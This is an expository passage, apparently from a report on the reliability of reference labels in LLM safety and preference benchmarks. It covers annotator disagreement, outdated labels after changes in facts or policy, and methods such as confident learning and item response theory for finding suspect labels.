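Language models also disagree about labels, even though they don't get tired. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five models label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, as safe or unsafe. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the responses.

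Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement over safety. Annotators may misunderstand the task, which calls for better training. The instructions may be ambiguous, which calls for clearer ones. Or people may have different values, which calls for a decision about whose values the labels should reflect.

To find out which source caused a disagreement, the team trains a simple model to imitate each annotator. The team first lists concepts that might matter for safety, such as ammunition, and marks which ones appear in each text. It then looks for combinations that predict when the annotator says "unsafe". To check this method, the team told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the imitation models showed the difference. The imitation models are approximate and reproduced 71% to 83% of the five models' labels on BeaverTails.

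The team then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, and compared their labels with those of safety experts. Some people made an annotation error by calling a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, when the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging a harmful statement. The experts had labelled these responses safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the objection has merit, because the instructions leave open whether changing the subject is enough. In both cases the annotator said "unsafe" and the expert said "safe", so the labels alone would not have shown which disagreements were errors.

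Disagreement among several models can help locate ambiguous items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagree with one another much more on texts that people disagree about. A single LLM judge is less useful for this. Zhang and colleagues found that it picks a winner about as often on pairs that divide annotators as on pairs with an agreed favourite.

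### When a label counts as an error

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a procedure for separating errors from valid variation and tests it on text inference. In this task, annotators read a premise and a hypothesis, then choose "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither.

Four annotators, mostly master's students in computational linguistics, labeled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label but had to explain each label in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations.

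At least a month after the first round ended, the same four annotators reviewed all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the writers' names removed. Each annotator judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, for a total of 7,732 judgments. The team counted a label as an error if no annotator still approved any explanation they had written for it.

In one item that illustrates the rule, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece. The hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5.

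| Label and explanation | Author | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment: "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | 4 | no | no | no | no |
| Neutral: the text says how low the price may be, not how high | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neutral: the text doesn't give the maximum cost | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contradiction: "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." | 2 | no | no | yes | yes |

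"Neutral" is the only one of the three labels that is not an error. "Entailment" is an error because annotator 4 rejected their own explanation for it. "Contradiction" is an error because annotator 2 no longer accepted it, even though two other people did.

Some errors were plain slips. On an item about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator justified the label "entailment" by writing that both texts suggest the speaker doesn't understand. The item has no such speaker, and all four judges, including the annotator who wrote the explanation, rejected it.

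In the second round, annotators reaffirmed 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations (89%). The 500 items started with 878 labels, counting each different label once per item. Of these, 749 passed the test, so 129 (15%) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors on 188 items (37.6%). That figure appears to include every item on which an annotator took back an explanation, even if another annotator's explanation still supported the label. The 129 labels that failed the test can affect at most 129 items (25.8%).

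These rates would be too high for an ordinary dataset, because all 500 items came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed. But even on items chosen for disagreement, annotators rejected many of their own labels when they reviewed them. Considerable variation also remained, with an average of 1.5 labels per item after self-validation.

Krippendorff's alpha, calculated so that partly overlapping sets of labels count as partial agreement, was 0.35 at the start. It rose to 0.50 when the team kept only the labels that annotators stood by, and to 0.69 when the team instead kept only those whose explanations at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of this rise is automatic, because nobody gave new labels in the second round and removing unpopular labels leaves a set on which people agree more.

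### Three hard cases

The first hard case is an annotator who is wrong and doesn't change their mind. In VariErr, annotators stood by 92 explanations for "neutral" that their peers rejected. Some of these annotators were probably mistaken, but their explanations passed the self-validation test. The problem is more obvious with facts. If an annotator insists that the teacher in the earlier arithmetic example earns $2,925 a week, the label is an error even if they confirm it every month for a year. Withdrawing a label is good evidence that it was an error, but standing by it is much weaker evidence that it is sound.

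The second is an annotator who was right and gives in. VariErr removed the names, which reduces social pressure, but annotators could still see that three explanations supported one label and only one supported another. People can change many of their labels after seeing what others think. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 people labelled messages from group discussions of chess puzzles, then revised their labels after seeing a reference answer. Their agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. *DeliChess* warns against treating the 92.3% as independent agreement, since it measures how people responded to the reference.

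Two annotators can agree well on a second pass even when both have changed their own scores a lot. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that when two people rescored a set of Estonian texts for subjectivity, each person's new scores correlated better with the other's new scores (0.678) than with their own earlier ones.

Annotators may also change their minds because they have learned something. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators labelling anti-autistic language changed some of their preferred labels after group discussions, which also helped them understand how their peers saw the task. One way to tell learning from giving in would be to have annotators judge their own explanations twice, first alone and then after reading the others. Withdrawing an explanation while alone would suggest a slip. An annotator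 who withdrew one after reading the others could say which argument had changed their mind.

In the third case, a minority has good reasons for its label. Self-validation works well here because a label survives if at least one annotator still accepts their own explanation for it. The peer test could remove the same label. In DICES, it might have removed the objection to chatbots that change the subject, depending on who the peers were. Xu and Jurgens warn that experts can be outnumbered on complex tasks. If one of the annotators on the number theory prompt had known that both algorithms were useless, the others might well have rejected that annotator's explanation because they couldn't follow it.

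Self-validation keeps the labels of both the stubborn annotator and the well-informed minority, while peer validation tends to remove both. Telling the two apart therefore requires someone who can assess the reasons behind the labels.

### From text inference to preferences

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested their method only on English natural language inference, but they expect it to work for other tasks. Applying it to preference labels would require several changes.

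The biggest difference is in what makes an explanation invalid. A premise about newspaper prices limits what a reader can reasonably conclude, but "I prefer shorter answers" makes sense as a reason for choosing almost any shorter answer, so judges would have little cause to reject it. It would help to split explanations into claims about the responses and statements of what the annotator values. Others can dispute the claim "The short answer leaves out nothing important" and check the claim "it says nothing about cost", but "I don't want to read 356 words about necklaces" is a matter of taste. A label would count as an error if it depended on a false claim, a slip, or a misunderstanding of the task, but not because others had different tastes. HelpSteer3-Preference already provides some of the material, since its annotators wrote short justifications for their choices.

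The wording of the second-round question also matters more. If people reverse many of their choices, asking them to choose again would make a lot of indecision look like error. VariErr instead has annotators judge whether the explanation makes sense for the label. An annotator who now prefers the longer necklace answer can still agree that brevity was a good reason for choosing the shorter one.

Annotators also need a way to say that both choices are reasonable. VariErr let them give several labels to an item, while preference tasks usually allow one choice or a tie. Someone who thinks one response suits beginners and the other experts doesn't necessarily think they are equally good.

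Annotators' explanations can be unreliable because people don't always know why they chose something. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that reported reasons can be rationalisations. Someone may pick a response for its confident tone and sincerely write that it was more accurate. A sound explanation still shows that there is a valid case for the label, even if it wasn't the annotator's actual reason. For someone checking a regression test, whether there is a valid case matters more than why the annotator chose the label.

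In practice, a tester often can't ask whoever gave the original label to explain it, because the original annotators have often moved on and many stored labels combine several people's votes. The tester would have to start again with new annotators, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, and see whether any of them can give a reason for the stored label that they still accept later.

This takes a lot of time. VariErr took each annotator about 41 hours, or 164 hours in total, which is about 20 minutes of combined work per item. At that pace, MultiPref's 10,461 pairs would take over 3,400 hours, and pairs of long responses would take more. Checking only the items that flip is much more realistic. The 100 flips in the earlier 1,000-pair example would take about 33 hours. *EVADE* (2025) tries to reduce the work by having language models write and check the explanations, again for text inference.

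For the pet prompt, the procedure could help distinguish explanations that look the same when only the label is available. Suppose the stored label favours the list of punishments, and new annotators defend it by saying the list contains only mild measures. If they reread the list, find that it recommends hitting the animal, and withdraw their explanation, the stored label is no longer supported by the reason they gave, and the flip to a refusal looks like a legitimate correction. If the list is mild, and annotators on both sides still stand by their reasons a month later, the flip is contested.

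## Labels that were right once and are now outdated

A label that an annotator chose carefully and for a good reason can still be wrong a few years later. The facts may have changed, the developer may have rewritten its policy, or people may now expect something different from a good answer. A reviewer can confirm a changed fact by looking it up and a changed policy by reading its text, which usually has a date, but can detect changed expectations only from people's judgments.

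### When the facts change

SelfAware, a set of test questions from 2023, lists China as the world's most populous country. The answer is now India, so if an update changes a model's answer from "China" to "India", the test scores it as a change from right to wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how common outdated labels are in SelfAware and four other popular factual tests.

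The team first had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. An automated search then looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025, and eight models answered the same questions. With L for the label, C for the current answer and M for the model's answer, the team calculated three measures over the time-sensitive questions:

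Dataset Drift Score = share of questions with L ≠ C

Evaluation Misleading Rate = share with M = C and M ≠ L

Temporal Alignment Gap = (share with M = C) − (share with M = L)

The drift score describes only the test. The misleading rate counts the current answers that the test marks as wrong. The gap is positive if a model agrees with the current facts more often than with the labels.

| Test | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate for GPT-4o-mini |
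|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 19.92% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 17.11% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 24.06% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 23.13% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 22.10% |

Between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive answers were outdated, but outdated answers made up only about 7% of all labels in TruthfulQA and under 1% in TriviaQA.

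Both ends of the 24% to 64% range are probably wrong, because they conflict with other figures that Jiang and colleagues report. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. Subtracting its misleading rate leaves 60.67% where the label matched the current answer, so at most 39% of these labels can be outdated. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini matched only the current answer on 24.06% of questions and only the label on another 11.02%. The label and the current answer must differ in both cases, so the drift score must be at least 35%. The two published scores also match, to two decimal places, the rates at which Qwen2.5-14B, another tested model, gave current answers on the same two tests, which suggests a copying error. About a third seems more plausible for the five tests overall.

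TruthfulQA's 36.88% figure depends on the accuracy of the search, and reviewers found 89.52% of a sample of the search's answers accurate. If every search error created a false mismatch, the true rate would be about 26%. The search could also miss outdated labels, since its instructions allowed it to accept information that was not the most recent. The drift score also doesn't separate labels that expired from labels that were wrong from the start.

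The tested models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024. More capable models may well conflict with old labels more often, because they can give more current answers. GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial model in the group, had the highest misleading rate on four of the five tests.

Outdated labels can hide an improvement or make one appear where there was none. On TruthfulQA, the gap was +15.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and −7.5 for Llama 3 8B. Replacing the labels with the search results would raise GPT-4o-mini's score on the whole test by about 3.1 points and lower Llama's by 1.5. On SelfAware, updating Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B raised agreement with the labels from 14.86% to 22.10% of time-sensitive questions, which the test would record as progress, but the share of current answers stayed at 28.62%.

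Whether a label is outdated can also depend on how the task is worded. BoolQ is a reading test that supplies a passage with each question, so a model that answers from the passage is doing what the test asks. When Jiang and colleagues included the passages, GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from +4.4 to −14.9 points, which they see as old text pulling the model towards obsolete answers. Similarly, a preference label comparing two summaries of a 2019 article still holds, but one comparing two answers to "who runs the company?" may be outdated. Adding a date to the question often solves the problem, though not where experts must first agree that the facts have changed, as with outdated medical answer keys.

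### When the written policy changes

A new policy can reverse a label even if the facts in the prompt and responses stay the same. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes such a change at OpenAI. The company had traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. With GPT-5 it moved to "safe completion", which is based on the safety of the answer instead. Training penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including those that help indirectly.

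OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a display, doing a school project or building explosives. Suppose a stored pair contains a flat refusal and a response that explains in general terms how professionals set up a display, without technical figures. An annotator who suspected bad intent would choose the refusal under the old policy, but the general explanation is better under the new one because it is safe and more useful. A test that kept the old label would mark the new model wrong for following its training.

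Yuan and colleagues report that human and automated evaluations favoured safe completions over the answers of models trained to refuse. That is a reason to prefer the new policy, but it does not make the old labels annotation errors, because the annotators applied the instructions they had.

Policies also differ between organisations at the same time. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a safety classifier trained to treat all critical medical queries as off limits. A health startup then allows general wellness explanations but not diagnoses, so a general explanation that used to count as unsafe now counts as safe. The paper's system handles such changes by reading the policy each time. One language model argues that a response breaks the policy, another defends the response, and a third decides.

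The team also used CourtGuard to audit existing safety datasets. When its verdict differed from a label, three people reviewed the case, and the team reversed the label only if all three accepted CourtGuard's reasoning. This reversed 14.67% of the labels sampled from BeaverTails and 14.44% of those from ToxicChat. Suleymanov and colleagues stress that the reversals don't mean the original datasets were "wrong". Some ToxicChat conversations, for instance, have an empty reply. The original label may reflect the user's toxic message, whereas an empty reply doesn't violate a policy for judging replies.

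Other reversals seem to correct plain errors. In BeaverTails, a factual description of foxglove, a garden plant that is poisonous in large amounts, was originally labeled "unsafe". The two reversal rates therefore include both labels that were wrong from the start and labels that make sense under a different policy.

Outdated labels can be easier to identify if a dataset records which rule each label depends on. For *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions. Five language models then judged whether each test item broke a specified rule, and the team kept the item only if at least four agreed. If a regulator repeals a rule, a tester can find every label that depends on it.

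People still disagree about some labels even when the rule is named. Human annotators agreed with the BabelSafe labels 81.6% of the time on average. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests whether models can apply changing policies to images, reports that annotators who saw the labels called 95% of them reasonable, but people who judged the images without seeing the labels matched them only 88% to 90% of the time.

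An LLM judge asked to relabel everything under a new policy may keep its old verdicts. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) calls a judge's tendency to change its verdict with the policy "steerability", and hypothesizes that safety training makes verdicts on severe, familiar harms very hard to change. A judge may also change its verdict when only the policy's wording has changed. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that verdicts flipped after rewrites of the policy that human annotators had certified as equivalent. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive judge to rewrites of one policy and the most sensitive to rewrites of another.

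### When people expect a different kind of answer

People's expectations can change while the policy stays the same. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests are refused. Suppose annotators once preferred a one-line refusal to one with an explanation because they found the longer one preachy. If people now want the explanation, the stored label is outdated, although both responses follow the same refusal policy.

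It is hard to prove that a label was once right and is now outdated. A new annotator who reverses the label may just have different tastes from the old one, and even the same annotator may choose differently the second time.

The direction of the reversals is more informative than their number. A tester could take a random sample of old pairs that each contain a short refusal and an explanatory one, and have new annotators label them again. If expectations have not changed, about as many labels should switch to the short refusal as to the explanatory one. If 100 labels switch and 70 of them now favour the explanatory refusal, the probability of a split at least that uneven without a change in expectations is below 1 in 10,000. This is McNemar's test again, with two rounds of labels in place of two models. The new annotators should come from a similar group and have the same instructions,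 because a change of annotators could otherwise produce the same result.

### Storing the reasons with the label

Updating a label is easier if someone has recorded how it came about. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, propose a method called Symbolic Preference Labeling. A language model fills in ten attributes, such as the topic of the prompt, whether the user asks for a specific method, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these attributes into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking orders the verdicts:

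helpful compliance (4) > justified refusal (3) > partial compliance (2) > unjustified refusal (1) > harmful compliance (0)

The response with the higher-ranked verdict wins. If the verdicts tie, or no rule covers one of the responses, the pair gets no label. Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 labels in their training set from the stored attributes, rules and ranking, without calling the language model again.

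The pet prompt shows how a rule change would work. The rules treat a substantive answer as helpful and a refusal as unjustified when the topic is benign, but treat the answer as harmful and the refusal as justified when the topic is sensitive and the user asks for a method. Suppose the language model has classified the topic as violence, which the company's old rules treated as benign, and the company now adopts the published rules, which treat violence as sensitive.

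| | Refusal | List of punishments |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Violence | Violence |
| User asks for a specific method | Yes | Yes |
| Response is a refusal | Yes | No |
| Response gives substantive information | No | Yes |
| Verdict under the old rules | Unjustified refusal (1) | Helpful compliance (4) |
| Verdict under the new rules | Justified refusal (3) | Harmful compliance (0) |

The label changes from the list to the refusal, and nobody has to reread the responses. If a reward model had switched to preferring the refusal, the switch would count as a negative flip under the old label and as correct under the new one.

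Changes like this can affect a large part of a dataset. Lyu and Rahmani took the 183 pairs with a sensitive topic and changed the stored topic to benign, which has the same effect as dropping the list of sensitive topics from the rules. This change reversed 90 of the labels.

A label can be reproducible even if the attributes behind it are wrong. The published definition of violence mentions assault, weapons used against people, and threats, but not animals, so the language model could easily have classified the pet prompt as benign. The new rules would then still favour the list, and every recomputation would give the same result.

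Lyu and Rahmani compared the prompt attributes assigned by a language model with the votes of six people. The topic matched on 147 of 187 prompts. Most of the 40 mismatches arose because the model could choose from ten categories and the people from only four, but on 14 prompts one chose a benign topic and the other a sensitive one. The model and the people agreed on 76% of prompts about whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. The study did not have people check the response attributes. When a different language model, GLM-4.5-Air, supplied the prompt attributes, 46 of the 465 labels reversed and 10 disappeared.

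Recomputation also works only if the new rule uses attributes that are already recorded. For example, a third response to the pet prompt advises against punishment and explains how to train the animal with rewards. If the language model records this as substantive information and not as a refusal, the rules class it as harmful compliance, just as they do instructions on hitting the animal. Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that the attribute cannot distinguish harmful instructions from a safe alternative. A developer that moved to safe completion would need a new attribute for this distinction, and a person or a model would have to reread every response to record it.

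### "Outdated" as an excuse

The obvious objection is that a developer can describe almost any regression as a change of policy. If the new model refuses too much, the team can announce that it now values caution and relabel the failures as correct. Storing the reason for each label doesn't prevent this, because the team can write a new rule that justifies the labels it wants.

The best safeguard is for the team to write down the new policy, relabel the test under it, and freeze both in a dated record before anyone sees the new model's results. If a policy appears only after a bad result, the old labels should still count for that release. When a label depends on a fact rather than a policy, the equivalent safeguard is a source showing that the answer had changed by the time of the test.

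The team should also choose which items to relabel without looking at how the new model did on them. The CourtGuard audit started from the items where CourtGuard disagreed with the labels, so wrong labels that matched its verdicts stayed in place. After the audit, the accuracy of one version of CourtGuard on BeaverTails rose from 75% to 89%, while that of WildGuard, a competing classifier, rose from 80% to 89%. Many of the label reversals may be justified, but the comparison favours CourtGuard because its disagreements determined which labels were reviewed.

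At least one reversal is doubtful. A user had asked which organisations to contact to locate chop shops in Los Angeles (places where thieves take stolen cars apart). The response suggested the police, the motor vehicle department, junkyards and towing companies. The audit changed the response's label from safe to unsafe, on the grounds that the advice could help someone find a chop shop. The original label seems at least as reasonable. All three reviewers were deciding whether to accept CourtGuard's argument, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be.

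Even a policy dated before a model's final tests may have been written to suit the model, because developers usually know roughly how it behaves long before then. A policy can also be so vague that it fits any result. To check for this, a team can ask annotators to apply the new policy to old pairs without telling them which response the new model favours. If the annotators can't agree on which response is better, the policy is too vague to show that the old label is outdated.

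A policy's date doesn't show that the policy is good. Users may prefer the old standard, as some did in the dispute over GPT-4o. The same flip can then be a legitimate correction under the developer's policy and a regression for those users.

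## Finding the labels that need a second look

A team that doubts its reference labels can seldom recheck them all. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, has about 14,000 questions, and Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, consider a full manual review of tests like this prohibitively expensive. Audits therefore usually start with a program that ranks items by how suspicious their labels look, and people check them from the top until they run out of time.

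Two measures describe how good such a list is:

precision at k = wrong labels among the first k items / k

sensitivity at k = wrong labels among the first k items / all wrong labels in the test

Suppose 150 of 1,000 preference pairs have wrong labels. Reviewing 100 pairs at random would find about 15 of them. Reviewing the first 100 entries in a list of suspect pairs would find 80 if the list has 80% precision that far down, but 70 wrong labels would remain. Precision is easy to measure because reviewers see how many of the suspects are wrong, while sensitivity, the share of all wrong labels that the review finds, is harder to measure because it depends on errors that nobody has found yet.

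### Confident learning

The best-known way to build such a list is an algorithm that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*. Cleanlab, the program that Pan and colleagues ran on five preference datasets, implements it. For a set of labelled images, it works like this:

1. Split the images into four parts, train a classifier on three, and have it estimate the probability of each possible label for the images in the fourth. Rotate the parts until every image has estimates from a classifier that never saw its label.
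2. For each label, such as "dog", take all the images that carry it and average the probability of "dog" across them. This average is the threshold for "dog".
3. Look for images on which some other label reaches its own threshold. If the threshold for "dog" is 0.80 and an image labelled "fox" has a probability of 0.85 for "dog", count it as a fox that is probably a dog.
4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong. Then rank the images by how far the probability of the stored label falls below that of the best alternative, and review that many from the top.

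The thresholds correct for a classifier that is overconfident about some labels. If it gives "dog" a high probability for every image, the threshold for "dog" is also high, and an image needs an even higher probability to exceed it.

Preference pairs have only two labels, "left is better" and "right is better". When the order of the responses is random, the two labels' thresholds should be about equal, and the method mostly amounts to checking whether a model trained on the other pairs strongly prefers the rejected response. The theory also fits preferences poorly, because it assumes that every item has one true label, which a contested pair lacks, and that the chance of an error depends only on that label. For randomly ordered pairs, the second assumption implies that errors are about as likely on easy pairs as on hard ones. If the annotators all made the same kind of mistake, the model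 will learn it and the method won't flag the affected pairs.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran the algorithm on ten well-known datasets and showed the flagged items to crowdworkers, with five reviewing each item. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five supported it. On average, 51% of the flagged items met this criterion.

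IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, is probably the most relevant dataset to preference labels, because its labels are also a choice between two options for a text. Of 1,310 suspect labels, 725 counted as errors. A majority of workers supported the opposite label on only 173 of these, and there was no majority on the other 552. Most of the "errors" therefore look more like disputes.

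### When stronger models move away from the label

Confident learning needs a classifier trained for the purpose, but newer methods use the answers that existing models have already given. On a sound item, models that do well on the rest of the test should choose the labelled answer more often than models that do badly. If the better models choose it less often, the item may be flawed.

Truong and colleagues measure this with correlations, for example between getting one item right and the total score. They ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by a related measure, each item's average correlation with all the others, and had people with relevant expertise review the 50 most suspicious in each. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the reviewed questions were flawed. The flaw can be in the grading rather than the label. On a question about the total price of some popsicles and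 ice cream bars, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A reviewer should therefore check how the grader processed an answer before blaming the label or the model.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed a more elaborate version and applied it mainly to preference tests. Item response theory comes from the design of human exams. It describes each item by a curve that gives the probability that a test taker of a given ability answers correctly. Land and Bikel use a curve with four parameters:

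P(model agrees with the label) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The parameter a sets how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. The floor c is the agreement rate of very weak models, about 1/2 on a pair if they guess. The ceiling d is the agreement rate the curve approaches as ability grows. It should be close to 1 on a sound item, because a strong enough model would nearly always choose the labelled answer.

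A low ceiling is therefore a warning sign, but estimates of d are unreliable. Most of them land almost exactly on 0 or 1, which makes it hard to rank items, and the fitting procedure can settle on a poor curve when a better one exists. Land and Bikel instead fit each item twice. With d fixed at 1, the curve rises from c towards 1 as models get stronger. With d fixed at 0, it falls from c towards 0. They then compare how well the two curves explain the verdicts:

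Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the average, over all models, of the log of the probability that the fitted curve gives to what each model actually did. A positive Δℓ means that the falling curve fits better, so stronger models tend to move away from the label.

Take a pair that ten models have judged, five weak and five strong. Three of the weak models and none of the strong ones agree with the label. The falling curve can match this closely, with 60% agreement among the weak models and almost none among the strong. The rising curve can't go down, so the best it can do is stay flat at the overall rate of 30%. Then

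ℓ(d = 0) = (3 ln 0.6 + 2 ln 0.4) / 10 = −0.34

ℓ(d = 1) = (3 ln 0.3 + 7 ln 0.7) / 10 = −0.61

and Δℓ is 0.27, which makes the label suspect. If the pair were simply too hard and all ten models guessed, both curves would stay flat at about 50% and Δℓ would be close to zero. This is the main advantage over counting how many models disagree with a label, which tends to flag hard items too.

The calculation requires an estimate of each model's ability. Land and Bikel first estimate ability from the 16,300 items on which better models already tended to agree with the label, then hold it fixed while they fit each item. Otherwise, the bad labels would affect the measure used to find them.

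They used 114 models from 2023 to 2026 and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four of which test preferences: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Before fitting, they set aside items on which every generative model gave the same answer, and items with no clear most common choice, such as pairs in which both responses refuse to answer "How do I beat my wife in checkers?"

Of the remaining 19,164 items, 874 had a positive Δℓ. Of these, 842 came from the preference tests (6.6% of the preference items) and 32 from the factual tests (0.5% of the factual items). One flagged pair is about business etiquette in Japan. The response labelled better states that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings, while the other covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

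To score the ranking, Land and Bikel needed a verdict on each label, and they got it from GPT-5.4. It read arguments for and against the label from up to six other models, then called the label wrong, correct or subjective. By these verdicts, 98% of the top 100 labels and 95% of the top 200 were wrong. Simpler rankings from the same data did less well, though the best of them came close:

| Ranking method | Precision in the top 200 |
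|---|---|
| Δℓ | 95.0% |
| Disagreement among the ten strongest models | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with scores on other items | 88.0% |
| Disagreement among all models | 73.5% |

These percentages leave out every item that GPT-5.4 called subjective, so they measure how well the methods separate wrong labels from correct ones, but not from contested ones. Separating wrong labels from contested ones is harder and matters more for preferences. With subjective items counted as successes, precision across all 874 suspects was 81%. Among items with a negative Δℓ, only 3% were wrong or subjective.

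GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing it barely changed the ranking, so the method doesn't depend on the judge's own answers. Still, a strong model given other strong models' arguments is likely to confirm the answers they share. The 95% is therefore good evidence that strong models agree about these labels, but weaker evidence that the labels are wrong.

Land and Bikel treated the labels of GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions written and checked by experts, as correct. Six of its 165 questions had a positive Δℓ, although only one ranked in the top 200. On these questions, weaker models seem to guess while stronger ones converge on the same tempting wrong answer, which is the same pattern a bad label produces. Land and Bikel therefore treat a high score as a reason to review an item rather than relabel it.

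A small team may also struggle to assemble a large panel. Precision in the top 100 stayed at 97% with 57 models, but fell to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. The signal also weakens if a model has learned a benchmark's mistakes, as one reward model in the panel may have done.

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) describes another method, which needs only three small models. It replaces the wrong options in a multiple-choice question with the names of unrelated cities and flags the question if models still answer it incorrectly. This works for factual questions, but not for preference pairs. A preference label only means that one response is better than the other, so replacing the other response changes the question.

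### When every model rejects the key

The simplest signal that a label may be wrong is that several models all choose the same different answer. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 chose the same answer and it differed from the answer key. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. Even if the key is right on all six, 91% of the disputed labels were wrong.

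One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer key had both falling. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63 questions. One of the remaining two had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different answer for the other. So the models' shared answer can't automatically replace the key, even when the key is wrong.

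Unanimous disagreement also misses many wrong keys. An earlier expert review, described in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), had already corrected 85 of the keys in Yue and Vance's set. All 12 models disagreed with the original key in only 34 of these cases, a sensitivity of 40%.

Results from medicine are less clear-cut. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer key for 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer had instructions to defend the key. Objections survived on 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 tested models had missed, but the key was plainly wrong on only 18 of them. On most of the others, the question was ambiguous or flawed, or a second answer was just as defensible. Such cases should be more common among preference labels than among medical exam questions.

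When a test has many options, it helps to check whether models choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. Most of the 160 had a sound answer key, but on seven of them at least 36 models chose the same answer, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

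This check doesn't work on preference pairs, because every model that rejects the label has to choose the same response. Three models that guess independently will all reject a label one time in eight. On a question with ten options, they would all choose the same wrong answer less than 1% of the time.

Models don't err independently either, even when they come from different companies. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model from Google and a larger Qwen model from Alibaba made mistakes that were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Yue and Vance's 12 models may therefore provide far fewer than 12 independent judgments.

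Models can also disagree with correct labels because of how a test was built. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar test, selected sentences that a fixed panel of models had gotten wrong. Some models then scored well below chance, as one would expect even if every label were correct.

### Reviewing only the failures

In a regression test, the flips are obvious candidates for label review. A team disappointed by a new version will naturally look at the items that version was marked wrong on, find some bad labels and correct them. The resulting score is biased, even though each correction may be justified.

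In the earlier 1,000-pair example, where 15% of the labels were wrong, the tester saw 29 negative flips, 12 of them legitimate corrections, and 71 positive flips, three of them real regressions. Suppose reviewers never make a mistake. The result still depends on which flips they see:

| Flips reviewed | Negative flips after review | Positive flips after review | Apparent net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
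| None | 29 | 71 | 4.2 points |
| Negative only | 17 | 83 | 6.6 points |
| Both kinds | 20 | 80 | 6.0 points |

Reviewing only the negative flips moves 12 items into the positive column but leaves the three hidden losses there. The gain now looks larger than the true 6.0 points. (Deleting the 12 items instead of relabelling them gives 54 points of difference per 988 items, or 5.5%, which is too low.)

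With n for the true loss rate, p for the true gain rate and e for the share of wrong labels, the apparent gain after a review of negative flips is

(p − n) + 2en.

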